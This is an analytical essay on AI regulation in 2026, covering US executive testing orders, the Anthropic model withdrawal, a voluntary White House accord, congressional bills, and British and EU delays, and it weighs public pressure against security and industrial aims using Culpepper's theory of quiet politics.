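In early June 2026 Trump asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Compliance with the order is voluntary, and agencies get up to 30 days with each model, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

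Public pressure is a poor explanation for the June order. OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face hack until July, and Jacob Coxon did not resign until September, both after the order. A government responding to voters would also normally publicise what it had done, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Officials' concern about cybersecurity is a better explanation for the order, and probably for the export controls too. Political hostility may also have played a part in the treatment of Anthropic, which had funded opponents of the administration's AI policy.

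This was also quiet politics, because officials dealt with a powerful company out of public view. The company lost, an outcome Culpepper's theory doesn't emphasise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in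 court. The same day, he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

Public alarm probably explains the timing of the signing. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, and a signing ceremony let him appear to be dealing with the danger. The companies had more influence than public alarm on the content. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The commitment to an outside auditor may have been new for the other four signatories.

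Culpepper's book describes a close precedent. In 1997 a Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive, with no union members, drew up a voluntary code on how companies should be run. Companies ignored nearly all of its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance treat the code as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper counts it as a success for the managers because they kept their defences against takeovers, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of the book.

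The accord could serve AI companies in the same way if it spares them a law. But the companies signed it amid intense publicity, unlike the Dutch code, so breaking it would be more embarrassing. The text also allows for its measures to become law later. And the accord did not satisfy the public, since most voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll still thought Trump and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously.

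### Congress before and after the midterms

In September, Senate leaders were discussing a much stronger measure. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their models. They also discussed letting the government block a release, a decision companies could challenge in court. The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

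The talks between these senators presumably began before Coxon's resignation, since Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported renewed disagreements within three days of it. That makes it doubtful that the resignation brought the senators together, as The News International claims, though Coxon may have made the talks more urgent.

The talks produced no law before the election. Senators disagreed about how far to go, the House left for its long recess, and Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough. By the end of that month, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterms was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that six days after the election, senators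 voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the energy costs of data centres and change federal permitting. Legislators, like local campaigners, have so far responded faster to worry about energy costs than about AI models.

The clearest change since the election is in the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on model safety. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed and that Trahan may go on without him.

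Voters may have pushed Trahan towards the stricter version, but her party had also just won both houses of Congress, so she needed Republican votes less.

A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. Several members of Congress have proposed, or plan to propose, compulsory "kill switches" or a ban on superintelligence. But as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas could become law or whether to override the states, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction.

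Trump could also veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With about 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need some 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Limits on selling advanced chips to China have moved faster than safety rules, though their aim is security more than safety. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of such chips through data centres abroad, and the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding further limits to the defence bill.

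### Britain and the European Union

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after taking office, it had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours regulation. In its polling, 89% of British adults agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.

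The government's industrial aims explain the delay best. Keir Starmer had promised to understand AI before regulating it and to give business political stability. With no election due and no large party campaigning on AI, ministers risked little by breaking the promise, which closely fits Key's idea of a permissive consensus.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, which was already law. Rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would be postponed from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had asked for more time, and the technical standards they needed were late. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the proposal is better evidence of Europe's worries over competitiveness than of its attitude to frontier AI.

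### Three readings of the record

Public pressure might now be constraining governments, governments might be responding to it with voluntary or symbolic steps, or policy might still follow security and industrial aims regardless of what the public wants. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main decisions.

| Decision | Pressure constrains | Symbolic response | Security and industrial aims |
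|---|---|---|---|
| Congress keeps the override out of two major bills, 2025 | Partly | Badly | Badly |
| Trump uses orders and lawsuits against state laws | Partly | Badly | Well |
| New York weakens its bill, December 2025 | Badly | Partly | Partly |
| Illinois requires audits, July 2026 | Well | Partly | Badly |
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | Badly | Badly | Well |
| Companies sign the accord, September 2026 | Partly | Well | Partly |
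| Congress passes no safety law in 2026 | Badly | Partly | Well |
| Britain has no bill by December 2025 | Badly | Badly | Well |

The idea that public pressure constrains governments fits Britain poorly, because large majorities there wanted rules and ministers did not introduce them. It also can't explain why the US government acted most forcefully before public alarm peaked.

Symbolic politics explains the accord and the renaming order, but forcing a company to withdraw its best models is a substantive change, as is a legally binding audit requirement, even a limited one.

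Security and industrial aims explain more of the decisions than either alternative. Trump's treasury secretary described AI policy as "pass/fail versus China", and governments depend on AI companies for investment whether or not those companies lobby, which Culpepper calls structural power. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September after company heads called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed the need for new rules the same day. But one of the White House's main industrial aims was to override state laws, and Congress refused to do so twice in six months.

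Pressure has therefore been more effective at denying companies a favour than at imposing a duty on them. The organised opponents of the override were mostly officials, parents and unions, so even this is only partly a victory for the general public. The lack of a federal law in December 2026 is weak evidence that pressure cannot produce one, because opinion on AI hardened less than a year before the midterms. American food campaigners waited more than twenty years for their law.

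### Whether pressure makes for bad rules

Critics worry that public anger will produce crude laws. Culpepper himself describes populist politics as "high-volume, low-content", and its distrust of experts could be harmful on a subject this technical. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

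The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence could have a similar problem. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secure computer systems, both of which existing models have arguably done. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban could cover models that nobody would call superintelligent, or leave courts to decide what "superintelligence" means.

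The other worry is polarisation, which could leave each party undoing the other's rules. In the interview, Culpepper replied that politics is already polarised and that anger gets worse when parties ignore it. He argues that corporate scandals are unusual because they can outrage people on both sides. He makes exceptions for issues that have already split the parties, as climate change has, and for scandals about people whom one party already dislikes. Liberals and conservatives had begun to divide over AI by the autumn of 2026, and Musk is an especially divisive company head, so Culpepper's reply is weaker for AI than it would have been a year earlier.

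Companies ignored a Dutch code that was drawn up with little public attention, so keeping the public out does not guarantee good policy. Public pressure seems to work best when somebody has a detailed proposal ready. After the data firm Cambridge Analytica was found to have taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users, a Californian property developer pushed for a referendum on privacy. Technology companies negotiated a law in 2018 to avoid it. When amendments threatened to weaken that law, he won a referendum in 2020 that made it harder to weaken.

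AI laws may also need to change more often than privacy laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a clause in one federal proposal that would stop states from acting for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the same panel as Schruers. A state can at least repeal a crude law while other states try something else, but a crude federal law that overrides them all would leave nothing to compare it with.
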